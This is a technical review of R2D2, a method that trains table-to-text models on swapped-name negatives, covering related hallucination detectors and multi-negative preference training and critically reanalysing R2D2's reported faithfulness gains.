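$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}}{\partial h_t} = (d_t - l_t)\, w$$

The gradient is $-0.3\,w$ at the right king and $+0.6\,w$ at Erishum. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes the state after the right king along $w$ and the state after Erishum in the opposite direction, which produces the separation that Nan and colleagues were looking for.

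But these are the states *after* the decoder has read the name. It chooses the name from the state after "predecessor of", which is the same for both sentences and has the detection label "original" in both. So the detection loss doesn't directly train the choice between the kings, as the likelihood and unlikelihood losses do. It can help only indirectly, by changing parameters that both tasks use. To recognise Erishum as wrong, for example, the model has to find the row for Sargon's son, and finding the same row one step earlier would give it the right name. The model could plausibly learn to do this, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

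### Steering the output with a classifier

Nan and colleagues describe detection only as a training loss, so any benefit has to come from how training changes the shared parameters. The classifier could also score finished sentences during generation and discard suspicious ones, or influence the choice of each word, but R2D2 does neither.

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, use a classifier to steer. Theirs gives a score $d(v)$ to every token $v$ in the vocabulary before the model picks one, where R2D2's gives a single score to a token the decoder has already read. The model then chooses from the combined probabilities

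$$p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{LM}}(v)\; d(v)^{\gamma}$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary probability, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the classifier and $Z$ makes the total 1.

In the earlier four-token example, $p_{\text{LM}}$ is 0.40 for the right king, 0.45 for Erishum, 0.10 for another wrong king and 0.05 for everything else. If the classifier gives the right king 0.9, the wrong kings 0.2 and the rest 0.5, then with $\gamma = 1$ the right king's probability rises to 0.73 and Erishum's falls to 0.18. With $\gamma = 5$, the right king's probability is above 0.99. The classifier can therefore change which token is most likely without any change to $p_{\text{LM}}$.

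Arora and colleagues tested this on contradictions in dialogue. They started from BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter encoder-decoder chatbot, and trained the classifier on replies that people labelled as contradictory or not. A separate classifier then evaluated each system's replies.

| System | Replies judged free of contradiction | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 77.0% | 0.20 |
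| Reranking of finished replies | 87.0% | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 88.0% | 7.35 |
| DIRECTOR, only the classifier trained | 91.4% | 0.24 |
| DIRECTOR | 92.1% | 0.19 |
| DIRECTOR, with extra regularisation | 94.2% | 0.24 |

FUDGE, an earlier method, is slow because a separate model checks the ten most probable tokens at each step. R2D2's classifier would also be slow if used for steering, because the decoder would have to read each candidate before scoring it. When a model scores the whole vocabulary, each training position has a label for only one token, so Arora and colleagues use the regularisation in the last row to push the scores of all the others towards 0.5.

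The fourth row bears most directly on R2D2. There, the researchers froze the rest of the model and trained only the classifier, so its training could not improve the shared representations. Contradictions still fell nearly as much as with joint training, which means that steering did almost all the work. Joint training mattered more for avoiding toxic replies, where the share judged safe rose from 60.7% to 77.5% with the frozen model and to 90.3% with joint training. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to a better classifier. Their main comparison does not include the opposite case, a jointly trained model with the classifier switched off, which would be the closest match to R2D2. (The judging classifier learned from the same contradiction data as DIRECTOR, so it may share some of its blind spots.)

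They also compared steering with unlikelihood training for reducing repetition, using GPT-2 as the base model. On a combined measure where lower is better, ordinary fine-tuning scored 74.75, token-level unlikelihood 32.08 and sequence-level unlikelihood 16.30. The best version of DIRECTOR scored 20.50 and did not require generating text throughout training.

In some experiments, joint training slightly worsened the perplexity of the part that predicts words, presumably because the two tasks shared the decoder's parameters. Arora and colleagues thought the effect might disappear in larger models.

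### Newer detectors

Researchers have since built many token-level detectors for large language models, mostly to monitor output rather than to improve the model that generates it. *Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate encoder with 440 million parameters, which reads the source and the finished answer together and estimates whether the source supports each token. Like ELECTRA, it uses the words on both sides of a token, but it can run only once the answer is complete. The whole answer gets the score of its least supported token. Luna detected answers with hallucinations with an F1 score of 75.9% on descriptions generated from structured data, a task it was not trained on.

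Obeso and colleagues read the hidden states of the model that writes the answer, as R2D2 does, and flag suspicious names as they appear. They check names against the web rather than a given source. They measure detection by AUC, the chance that a made-up name gets a higher score than a real one. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a linear layer like R2D2's reached 0.87 with the model left unchanged. Training small adapters inside the model as well raised this to 0.90. An uncertainty measure based on comparing several sampled answers reached 0.71. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a linear layer misses part of the signal and reports better detection with a small neural network in its place.

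These detectors still make too many mistakes to work as a simple filter. The best ones that Obeso and colleagues built caught about 70% of the made-up names in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the real names. When they stopped the model from answering a factual question as soon as the detector flagged something, a larger share of its remaining answers were right, but achieving a meaningful drop in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers.

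### Does learning to detect errors improve the writing?

The theoretical result by Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, ties errors in writing to errors in classification, but it does not establish that R2D2's detection task makes the generator write fewer errors. Their classifier uses the model's own probabilities, whereas R2D2's detection layer is a separate output, so that layer could recognise every wrong king while the next-token probabilities still favoured Erishum. The inequality also works in only one direction, so a model that separates true from false well may still make errors in writing.

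A model can also be good at writing answers but poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one of the models was better than people at writing an answer but worse at picking the right answer from a list. On XSum, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. These models are old and had no special training for the task, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it does show that a model can write well without the kind of discrimination that R2D2 trains.

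Obeso and colleagues found some signs that detection training changes what a model writes. Anecdotally, some of their models with trained adapters became more willing to admit uncertainty. The researchers treated such changes as a side effect and tried to suppress them with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. With a suitable weight on this penalty, the output stayed almost the same and the model was still a good detector, with an AUC of 0.89.

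Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) intended this change in *RAGognizer*, the recent method most similar to R2D2's detection task. RAGognizer attaches a small neural network to the middle layer of a language model, whereas R2D2 uses the last layer. It trains the network and the language model together, giving equal weight to predicting the next token and detecting hallucinated ones. The detection loss reaches only the lower half of the model, and the layers above learn from next-token prediction alone.

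The examples also differ from R2D2's. They are answers that four language models wrote to questions about retrieved Wikipedia passages. The answers contain real hallucinations, which Gemini 2.5 Flash marked token by token. The facts were too recent for the models to know from training, and half of the questions had no answer in the passages.

| | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on reference answers | Llama 2 7B, with detection | Qwen3 4B, original | Qwen3 4B, with detection |
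|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with hallucinations | 56.98% | 43.83% | 13.29% | 5.57% | 3.59% |
| When the passages held the answer | 43.02% | 60.89% | 15.53% | 8.25% | 5.50% |
| When they did not | 70.94% | 26.78% | 11.06% | 2.89% | 1.69% |
| Refusals to answer (ideally 50%) | 23.04% | 66.63% | 45.21% | 45.17% | 46.79% |

Llama 2, an old model, improved greatly with detection training, partly because it learned when to refuse. Qwen3 hallucinated far less to begin with, and the training removed about a third of its hallucinations. Ridder and colleagues did not test whether either model got worse at other tasks.

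They credit the improvement to detection, but their comparison does not quite isolate its effect. As their loss is written, the model with detection also learns to predict the tokens of the annotated answers, while the comparison model learned from reference answers, so the two seem to have trained on different text. They did not train a control model on the same annotated answers with the weight on detection set to zero. For Qwen3, they had no fine-tuned comparison model. Nan and colleagues, by contrast, trained R2D2 with detection alone, with unlikelihood alone and with both.

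## What the combined method achieved on table descriptions

R2D2 produced faithful sentences more often than ordinary fine-tuning did on FeTaQA, slightly more often on ToTTo, and hardly more often on LogicNLG. Most of the improvement seems to come from the unlikelihood loss, and the detection task adds little. Several of the smaller differences that Nan and colleagues reported in 2022 could be due to chance.

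### Results on the three datasets

The baseline was T5-base fine-tuned only on the reference sentences. For R2D2, Nan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base the same way for 15 epochs, then continued training it with the combined loss. They tried many versions of the method and reported the best one for each dataset. The ToTTo scores are for its development set because the test set comes without references.

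| Dataset | NLI-Acc, ordinary fine-tuning | NLI-Acc, R2D2 | BLEU, ordinary fine-tuning | BLEU, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTaQA | 74.79 | 77.93 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| LogicNLG | 84.11 | 85.57 | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| ToTTo | 90.29 | 91.27 | 48.7 | 49.2 |

NLI-Acc rose on all three datasets, with the largest gain on FeTaQA. That gain of 3.1 points means the entailment classifier accepted 63 more of the 2,003 sentences.

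These results were a new state of the art, as Nan and colleagues say, but partly because the baseline was already strong. On LogicNLG, the best earlier system had an NLI-Acc of 76.9, and ordinary fine-tuning of T5 reached 84.11. So 7.2 of the 8.7 points by which R2D2 beat that system can be achieved without training on false sentences.

A model can become more faithful simply by writing less, since a short sentence contains fewer claims that could be wrong. That does not seem to have happened on FeTaQA or ToTTo. METEOR, a score that gives extra credit for covering the words of the reference, rose by about one point on both. The translation edit rate, which measures how much editing would turn the output into the reference, got worse by about two points. Longer sentences would explain both changes. On LogicNLG both measures moved the other way, which suggests shorter sentences. (This is an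 inference, because Nan and colleagues do not report sentence lengths.)

They also compared the names in the output with those in the table and the reference. On FeTaQA, the share of names that were in the table but not in the reference fell from 24.9% to 23.8%. These include wrong names like Erishum, the kind of error that the swapped negatives imitate, so one might have hoped for a larger fall than about one point. On ToTTo, the share rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.3%.

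### What the classifier gets wrong

To test how well NLI-Acc measures faithfulness, Nan and colleagues replaced a growing share of the FeTaQA test references with false versions. With no replacements, the classifier accepted 86.2% of the sentences, so it wrongly rejects about 14% of true ones. With every sentence replaced, it still accepted 36.2%, though its error rate on false sentences may be slightly lower because some of the "false" versions may have been true. NLI-Acc fell by 12 to 13 points for each additional quarter of the sentences replaced.

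So when 100 true sentences become false, the classifier accepts only about 50 fewer. At that ratio, a 3.1-point rise in NLI-Acc would mean about 6.3 more true sentences per hundred. This assumes that the model's errors are as easy to detect as the swapped names in the check. Nan and colleagues note that they did not test other kinds of error, such as wrong relations.

The check also somewhat favours R2D2, because it shows that NLI-Acc responds to swapped names, which R2D2 trains on. If training reduced these errors but not wrong relations, a metric that detects swaps better than wrong relations would overstate the overall improvement.

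NLI-Acc is even harder to interpret on the other two datasets. The classifier accepted 90.3% of the baseline's sentences on ToTTo, a higher share than it accepted of the human-written references on FeTaQA. Error rates from one dataset therefore can't be used to convert a score on another into a share of true sentences.

### What human raters found

Three people rated 200 examples from each dataset. They saw the input, the reference and one sentence from each system. They counted a sentence as faithful if the input supported every fact in it and, for FeTaQA, it contained only facts needed to answer the question. They also judged whether each sentence covered at least as many facts as the reference. The percentages are shares of 600 ratings per system.

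| Dataset | Faithful, ordinary fine-tuning | Faithful, R2D2 | Difference in ratings | Covers the reference, ordinary fine-tuning | Covers the reference, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTaQA | 61.33% | 68.67% | +44 | 54.83% | 61.83% |
| LogicNLG | 40.67% | 41.17% | +3 | 69.00% | 66.50% |
| ToTTo | 81.00% | 83.16% | +13 | 81.17% | 84.67% |

R2D2 gained 7.3 points on FeTaQA, close to the 6.3 estimated from the classifier's error rates. Its coverage also rose, so it did not become more faithful there by leaving out information.

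On ToTTo, 11 of the 13 additional ratings came from the half of the sample whose tables have column headings not seen in training. One would hope to see an improvement there, because the model can't rely on familiar combinations of columns. But 11 ratings out of 300 is few, and the raters agreed less about faithfulness on ToTTo (about 0.4, corrected for chance) than on FeTaQA (about 0.6) or LogicNLG (about 0.7).

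The difference between two systems on FeTaQA has a standard error of about 4 points. It would be about 2.7 points if all 600 ratings were independent, but three people rated each sentence and often agreed. Comparing the two systems table by table would lower the standard error. The FeTaQA gain is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The ToTTo gain could easily be chance, and there is no sign of a gain on LogicNLG. Nan and colleagues do not say whether the raters knew which system wrote each sentence.

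### Why LogicNLG hardly improved

On LogicNLG, the automatic scores differ from the raters' judgments. The classifier accepted 84% of the baseline's sentences, twice the share that the raters found faithful. Another automatic score, SP-Acc, checks each sentence by translating it into a small program and running it on the table. SP-Acc rose from 45.97 to 50.80, the largest gain on any faithfulness score, but the raters saw almost no change.

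Nan and colleagues blame the swapped negatives, since many LogicNLG comparisons stay true after a swap. This is a good explanation, but it may not be the only one.

*LoFT* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system from the same research group, includes an example of R2D2's output that points to a second cause. The table lists five golfers and their earnings, with Hale Irwin first at about 24.9 million and Bruce Fleisher fourth at about 14.0 million. One of R2D2's five sentences says Fleisher earned the most. Swapping names would work properly here, because only one golfer can have the highest earnings, so replacing the correct name always makes the sentence false. To get the name right, however, a model has to compare five numbers. The penalty on a wrong name can teach the model that "Fleisher" was wrong in one training table, but it does little to help it find the largest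 number in the next.

Methods that train a model on reasoning support this explanation. *PLOG* (2022) first teaches a model to write logical forms (formal expressions that a program can evaluate on the table) and then sentences. It beat T5 by a wide margin on how well the sentences followed logically from the table.

On LogicNLG, R2D2 reduced the share of names that were in neither the table nor the reference from 11.4% to 5.8%. The share that were in the table but not in the reference rose from 61.6% to 67.1%. Many of these names are correct, because any true statement about the table is acceptable. But the raters did not find more sentences faithful than before, so R2D2 may partly have replaced invented names with names from the table in claims that were still false.

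### How much of the gain could be chance

Nan and colleagues report no repeated runs or significance tests, so the sampling error has to be estimated from the size of the test sets. With 2,003 sentences, an NLI-Acc of about 75 has a standard error of about 1.0 point. If two systems' results are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.3 points, so the headline gain of 3.1 points is 2.3 standard errors. An approximate 95% interval for the gain is 0.5 to 5.8 points.

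This assumption is too cautious in one way, because both systems described the same tables. If the classifier's verdicts on the two systems differed for one sentence in five, for example, the standard error of the difference would be only about 1.0. LogicNLG and ToTTo have larger evaluation sets, roughly 4,300 and 7,700 sentences, but smaller gains, each about two standard errors under the cautious assumption.

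A paired test would settle this, and Merimi and colleagues used one in their 2026 study of ToTTo. They compared the models' scores example by example and corrected for the number of tests. Fine-tuning gave the best overall BLEU score in the study, but its advantage over the same model without fine-tuning was not significant on BLEU or either of the other two reference-based scores.

Sampling error also leaves out random variation between training runs. Two runs with the same settings can produce different models, depending on the order of the examples and the initial values of the detection layer. The FeTaQA results suggest that this variation matters. With sentence-level detection alone, NLI-Acc was 74.59 with three negatives per sentence, 77.13 with five and 74.64 with ten. There is no obvious reason for five to do so much better than both three and ten, so much of the 2.5-point gap is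 probably noise.

Choosing the best result adds a further bias. Nan and colleagues trained 35 versions of R2D2 on FeTaQA and report test scores for all of them, but they don't describe using development data to choose among them. The best of 35 noisy scores will usually be better than the score the same system would get on new tables, and the baseline, with only one score, did not have this advantage.

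FeTaQA and ToTTo also overlap somewhat. According to *LakeQA* (2026), FeTaQA's creators started from ToTTo's tables and descriptions and had annotators write questions that the descriptions would answer. Improvements on both are therefore weaker evidence than improvements on two unrelated datasets would be.

### Which loss produced the gain

Nan and colleagues concluded that the best configuration needs both unlikelihood and detection. Readers can check this against the full FeTaQA results. The team trained each combination of losses with 1, 3, 5, 10 or all available swapped negatives, and with two different numbers of model-based ones.

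The averages below are calculated from those results and cover the five runs with swapped negatives. The last column counts all seven runs.

| Added to ordinary likelihood training | Average NLI-Acc | Average BLEU | Runs with a higher NLI-Acc than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline, one run) | 74.8 | 30.5 | |
| Sentence-level detection | 75.2 | 29.6 | 3 of 7 |
| Token-level detection | 75.0 | 30.1 | 4 of 7 |
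| Unlikelihood | 77.0 | 30.9 | 6 of 7 |
| Unlikelihood and sentence-level detection | 77.1 | 30.9 | 7 of 7 |
| Unlikelihood and token-level detection | 77.3 | 31.0 | 7 of 7 |

Unlikelihood alone raised the average by 2.2 points, about nine tenths of the combined methods' gain. Detection alone did little. Half of its 14 runs beat the baseline, as one would expect if it had no effect. Adding detection to unlikelihood raised the average by a further 0.2 to 0.3 points, or three to seven sentences out of 2,003. Within each row, single runs typically differ from the average by about a point, so this further gain is far too small to distinguish from noise.

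The claim that R2D2 needs both losses is too strong. Unlikelihood alone with three negatives scored 77.93 on NLI-Acc, the same as the configuration that Nan and colleagues reported as their best. The reported best did slightly better on BLEU (31.5 against 31.1) and on PARENT, which measures word overlap with both the table and the reference (45.32 against 44.59). The three highest NLI-Acc scores, from 78.18 to 78.33, all come from runs that used both losses, but their lead over 77.93 amounts to only five to eight sentences.

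The gain from unlikelihood does not depend on picking a lucky run, because 20 of the 21 runs with unlikelihood beat the baseline. The baseline was a single run and could have scored low by chance, but the detection-only runs had similar scores, which makes that less likely. Those runs also trained further from the fine-tuned model, so extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. The true gain on NLI-Acc is probably closer to 2 points than to the reported 3.1. The reported gain on PARENT mostly disappears in the averages, which are between 44.1 and 44.4 for the three methods with unlikelihood and 44.2 for the baseline.

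It is less clear which part of the unlikelihood loss is responsible. With three negatives per sentence, its likelihood term also trains the model three more times on nearly the whole reference. Nan and colleagues did not test this extra training without the penalty. They also did not test penalising random words, which gave Welleck and colleagues more than half of their reduction in repetition. The results therefore show that this loss helps on FeTaQA, but not how much of the benefit depends on the penalised names being false.

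### Swapped names or the model's own errors

Nan and colleagues also concluded that knowledge-based negatives (the swapped names) work better than model-based ones. They had many more swapped negatives, so a fair comparison has to use similar numbers. Their results allow two such comparisons, one with a single negative per sentence and one with about three (exactly three swapped negatives against all the model-based ones, which average 3.5). These are the NLI-Acc scores:

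| Added loss | One negative, swapped | One negative, model-based | About three, swapped | About three, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level detection | 75.79 | 76.83 | 74.59 | 74.69 |
| Token-level detection | 74.64 | 75.39 | 75.74 | 74.44 |
| Unlikelihood | 75.39 | 74.34 | 77.93 | 77.33 |
| Unlikelihood and sentence-level detection | 76.14 | 77.58 | 76.44 | 75.39 |
| Unlikelihood and token-level detection | 75.79 | 75.28 | 77.73 | 75.19 |
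| Average | 75.55 | 75.88 | 76.49 | 75.41 |

With one negative per sentence, model-based negatives did better than swapped ones in three of the five rows, by 0.3 points on average. With about three per sentence, swapped negatives did better in four of the five rows, by 1.1 points on average, and the difference in the remaining row was two sentences. BLEU scores followed a similar pattern, with model-based negatives scoring higher in four of five comparisons with one negative per sentence and swapped negatives scoring higher in all five with about three.

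The evidence favours swapped names only when there are several negatives per sentence. The preprint states that the advantage holds when everything else is equal, but the runs with a single negative contradict that. One possible reason is that a model's first wrong guess is a mistake it is likely to make, while further samples add names that are less plausible or not really wrong. This is speculation, and with only one run per setting, the pattern could be partly luck. Nan and colleagues report no run that mixed the two kinds of negative.

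Swapped negatives still look like the better practical choice for tables. They take less computation to make, since the program doesn't have to run a language model for every name, and there are enough of them to use several per sentence.

### Later tests and current models

No independent group appears to have retrained R2D2 and published the results. The closest thing to a replication is *LoFT*, by Zhao and colleagues, which shares four authors with the R2D2 paper. It reports the same LogicNLG scores for R2D2 as the original paper and adds a score from a second entailment classifier, TAPEX-Acc. R2D2 scored 85.6 on NLI-Acc but only 60.2 on TAPEX-Acc, although both classifiers learned from the same collection of true and false statements about tables. *LoFT* cites earlier work that found NLI-Acc scores too high and TAPEX-Acc more reliable.

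*LoFT* also reports a human evaluation in which four expert annotators rated R2D2's sentences for 50 LogicNLG tables, five sentences per table, without knowing which system wrote them. They found 71.5% of the sentences faithful, compared with 41.17% in the original study. Both studies stated the same criterion for this dataset, so the 30-point gap must come from the choice of tables or from how strictly the annotators applied the criterion. The gap is many times larger than any effect of R2D2's training, so human percentages from different studies can't be compared directly. *LoFT* also does not test the training method itself, because its comparison did not include a T5 with ordinary fine-tuning.

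Even TAPEX, the more reliable classifier, may judge newer models' output poorly. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) prompted open models to write sentences about tables, including some from LogicNLG. TAPEX's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.11 with human annotations, compared with 0.53 for a language model used as a judge. On LogicNLG tables, TAPEX accepted 84.4% of the sentences by Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 60.2% for R2D2, although the samples differed. Human annotators checked 250 sentences about these tables from each of four models and marked between 67 and 83 incorrect passages per model. Errors were still common in early 2025, but the two human evaluations of R2D2 disagree too much to show whether the newer models make fewer errors than R2D2 did.

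Larger models with ordinary fine-tuning later scored higher than R2D2 on BLEU. Duong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on FeTaQA, and the models scored 39.7 and 41.5, compared with 31.5 for R2D2. The inputs may have differed, since FeTaQA also marks the cells that support each answer. Duong and colleagues also report an entailment score, but it can't be compared with NLI-Acc because it also counts missing facts.

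Without fine-tuning, recent models get low BLEU scores on FeTaQA, more because of style than inaccuracy. *From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 13.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 10.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 38.4 for TableLlama, an older model fine-tuned on tables. The paper's own system scored 32.6, about the same as R2D2. A language-model judge rated 78.6% of that system's answers factually correct, and Kwok and colleagues attribute much of the gap between it and TableLlama to correct answers that were worded differently from the reference.

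According to *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), large language models now describe structured data well without fine-tuning for the task, but faithfulness remains a central problem. Priyanka and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned T5 with newer models on WebNLG, where the input is a short list of facts, rather than on R2D2's datasets. When the input had one fact, two judge models each rated fewer than 5% of every system's outputs unfaithful. With five facts, the two judges' rates were 31% and 24% for T5-large, a bigger version of R2D2's model with only ordinary fine-tuning, 11% and 3% for GPT-5 mini, and 5% and 4% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

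## How many negatives help, and where the gains level off

R2D2's swaps produce an average of about 33 false versions of each FeTaQA sentence, but most of the improvement in faithfulness comes from the first three. Training on more moves the model's wording further from the references and improves faithfulness little, if at all.

### The sweep on FeTaQA

Nan and colleagues trained R2D2 with 1, 3, 5, 10 or all available swapped negatives per true sentence. They concluded that more negatives do not necessarily help and that three to five seems best in most cases.

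Detection alone did little for faithfulness, so the useful runs are those with the unlikelihood loss. Each number of negatives has three such runs: unlikelihood alone, unlikelihood with sentence-level detection, and unlikelihood with token-level detection. The table shows the average scores of the three runs. TER, the translation edit rate, counts edits per 100 reference words, so a lower score means the wording is closer to the reference.

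| Negatives per sentence | NLI-Acc | BLEU | METEOR | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning, one run) | 74.8 | 30.5 | 55.2 | 66.4 |
| 1 | 75.8 | 30.4 | 55.6 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 77.4 | 31.2 | 56.2 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 56.0 | 68.9 |
| 10 | 77.1 | 31.2 | 56.2 | 70.3 |
| All (32.6 on average) | 78.0 | 30.9 | 55.9 | 71.3 |

Three negatives give about four fifths of the largest gain in NLI-Acc. Using all the negatives gives the highest average, but it beats using three by 0.7 points, or about 14 of the 2,003 test sentences, and single runs vary by about a point. The best number also differs across the three settings. NLI-Acc peaked at 3 negatives with unlikelihood alone, at 10 with sentence-level detection added, and at "all" with token-level detection added. The gains seem to level off at about three negatives rather than peak between three and five.

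TER keeps rising after faithfulness has levelled off. With all the swaps, it is five points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, or about one extra edit in a 20-word answer. METEOR, which is higher when an answer covers more of the reference's words, hardly changes after three negatives, so the extra edits don't seem to come from fuller answers.

Using three to five negatives per training example is still sensible. It gives nearly the same NLI-Acc as using every swap, and the outputs stay closer to the references. It also takes much less computation, because the decoder processes four to six sentences per example instead of about 34.

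### Why more swaps add so little

The penalty on a wrong name shrinks as the name becomes less likely, and most names in a long column are already unlikely. R2D2 also divides the loss by $N+1$, where $N$ is the number of false versions, so each extra version reduces the weight of all the others.

An example with 33 kings shows how these two effects combine. After "predecessor of", the model gives the right king a probability of 0.5, Erishum 0.3, and the other 31 kings equal shares of the remaining 0.2. Every false version changes only this name, and Erishum is always among the replacements. The table leaves out $\lambda$, the weight that balances writing against detection. Its last column gives the total upward push on the right king's logit from the likelihood and unlikelihood losses.

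| False versions | Weight of the true sentence | Combined weight of the false ones | Weight of each word before the name | Push on the right king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.030 | 0.970 | 1 | 0.025 |

Penalising 32 names instead of one raises the push on the right king's name only from 0.71 to 0.81, because the other 31 names have a probability of about 0.006 each and the penalty barely acts on them. The loss then divides this push by 33 instead of 2. The words before the name keep their full weight because every false version repeats them, so as $N$ grows, a larger share of the training goes into words that the model already predicts well.

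This is less damaging than the last column suggests. Words that the model predicts well produce small gradients, so they don't compete much with the name. Adafactor, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales its updates, so shrinking all the gradients would change little. The division also doesn't change the balance between the right name and each wrong name.

The detection-only runs help test whether the reference's smaller weight causes the drift in wording. If these runs use the same formula without the unlikelihood terms, the true sentence's likelihood loss is still divided by $N+1$, and no false version repeats its words. The reference therefore loses even more weight relative to the rest of the training. Yet TER averaged over the two detection-only settings is 67.7 with one negative and 67.2 with all of them, so the drift must come mainly from something in the unlikelihood loss.

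The runs with model-based negatives suggest that the penalty itself causes the change in wording. Averaged over the same three unlikelihood settings, going from one model-based negative to all available ones (3.5 per sentence) raised TER from 68.7 to 71.9, while NLI-Acc rose only from 75.7 to 76.0. Three or four of the model's own wrong names therefore changed the wording about as much as 33 swapped ones. These model-based negatives repeat the reference no more often than three swaps do, but the model is more likely to write them, so the penalty is stronger.

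Some swaps leave the sentence true, and this problem grows only slightly with the number of negatives, $N$. If the program picks swaps at random, the share of true ones, $s$, is the same for any $N$. Their combined weight in the loss is $sN/(N+1)$, which rises from $0.75s$ with three negatives to $0.97s$ with 32. This increase could still matter on LogicNLG, where $s$ may be large, but Nan and colleagues published the sweep only for FeTaQA, where the question usually determines the right name.

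The false versions may also be redundant. Each sentence that names the wrong king trains the model against the same error, reading the wrong row, so after three examples, another 29 may add little. A sentence with the right king in the wrong relation would train it against a different error. Redundancy would explain the plateau in faithfulness but not the change in wording.

A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. It would start from two of the existing settings, three fixed swaps and all the swaps, and change one thing at a time:

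- Draw three new swaps from the full pool on each pass over the data. This gives the variety of the full set with the weights of $N=3$. If it does no better than three fixed swaps, the extra names are probably redundant. (Liu and colleagues saw a small gain from fresh negatives in news summarisation.)
- Use all the swaps, but give the true sentence half the total weight and leave the unchanged words of the false sentences out of the loss. An improvement would point to the weighting.
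- Keep only the three names that the model currently finds most probable. If this matches or beats the full set, the unlikely names were contributing nothing.
- Remove swaps that leave the sentence true. This would be most informative on LogicNLG, where a program could check many of the comparisons.

Each version would need several training runs, since the differences of interest are about as large as the variation between runs.

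### Several negatives in preference training

DPO normally uses one rejected reply per prompt. Researchers have extended it to use several, and some have varied the number much more systematically than Nan and colleagues did.

In *DynamicPO*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of negatives in a recommendation task. They trained Llama 2 7B to pick the next item in a user's listening history from 21 candidates, one of which is correct. They used 1 to 19 negatives per history under three losses. DMPO compares the correct item with the average of the negatives. MPPO, which Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed for chatbots, compares the preferred reply with each rejected one separately. S-DPO gives more weight to negatives that the model still confuses with the correct item.

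| Loss | Best accuracy | Accuracy with 19 negatives | With 19 negatives and DynamicPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 63.3% (3 negatives) | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| MPPO | 69.2% (5 negatives) | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| S-DPO | 67.5% (19 negatives) | 67.5% | 68.4% |

DMPO and MPPO declined after a peak, while S-DPO kept improving. However, the numbers come from a small dataset of 1,220 listening histories, with a tenth used for testing, so DMPO's drop from its peak to its low of 58.5% at 15 negatives amounts to about six test cases.

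Hu and colleagues blame easy negatives, which the model already finds less probable than the correct item. These far outnumber the hard negatives and dominate the average, so training keeps widening the already wide gap between them and the correct item. During DMPO training, the loss fell while the share of negatives at least as probable as the correct item rose from 6.3% to 7.6%.

DynamicPO addresses this by keeping, at each step, only the negatives that are more probable than the correct item. If there are none, it sorts the negatives into three groups by probability and keeps the most probable group. It also adjusts the strength of the training for each negative, but most of the improvement comes from the selection. On a dataset of book reviews with about 600 test cases, selection alone raised DMPO's accuracy with 15 negatives from 53.5% to 66.8%, a gain far too large to attribute to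 chance. Always keeping the three most probable negatives did almost as well, at 66.5%.

This fits R2D2's plateau reasonably well. The unlikelihood penalty fades separately for each name, so easy negatives have little effect on the scores, much as in S-DPO. That may be why R2D2's faithfulness levels off instead of falling as DMPO's accuracy does. But R2D2 still runs the decoder and likelihood training on every false sentence, even the easy ones. The third version of the experiment above would apply Hu and colleagues' remedy to tables.

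Two studies of models that take both images and text suggest that the choice of negatives matters as well as their number. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, paired each correct answer with three images that it does not describe. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, DPO with no negative images improved the average score by 21.1% over the original model. Adding three random images raised the improvement to 22.2%, and adding three chosen to be difficult and different from one another raised it to 30.1%. *PerPO* (2025) reports gains from 2 to 20 sampled answers, but the gains shrink as the number of answers grows, which the paper attributes to a loss of variety among the negatives.

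*DCRM* (2025) makes a similar claim about variety on weaker evidence. It increased the number of replies sampled per prompt from five to eight, then chose one preferred and one rejected reply from them. The score on one chat benchmark rose from 22.41 to 23.35. The paper describes this as a diminishing return and suggests that replies from a single model may be too alike. But two pool sizes are too few to show whether returns diminish, and enlarging the pool does not add negatives to the loss.

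### Near misses and easy mistakes

So far, "how many" has meant negatives per true sentence, but we can also count how many true sentences have any negatives. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that a few hundred can be enough. They trained two small adapters on Mistral 7B, one to imitate correct answers to school science questions and the other to imitate wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, their system scores each option by its log-probability under the first adapter minus that under the second.

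Training on all 6,615 correct answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, while accuracy with the second adapter reached 81%. Most of the rise came in a jump between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points in eight training updates, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few wrong answers can't have taught the model much science and must have brought out knowledge it already had.

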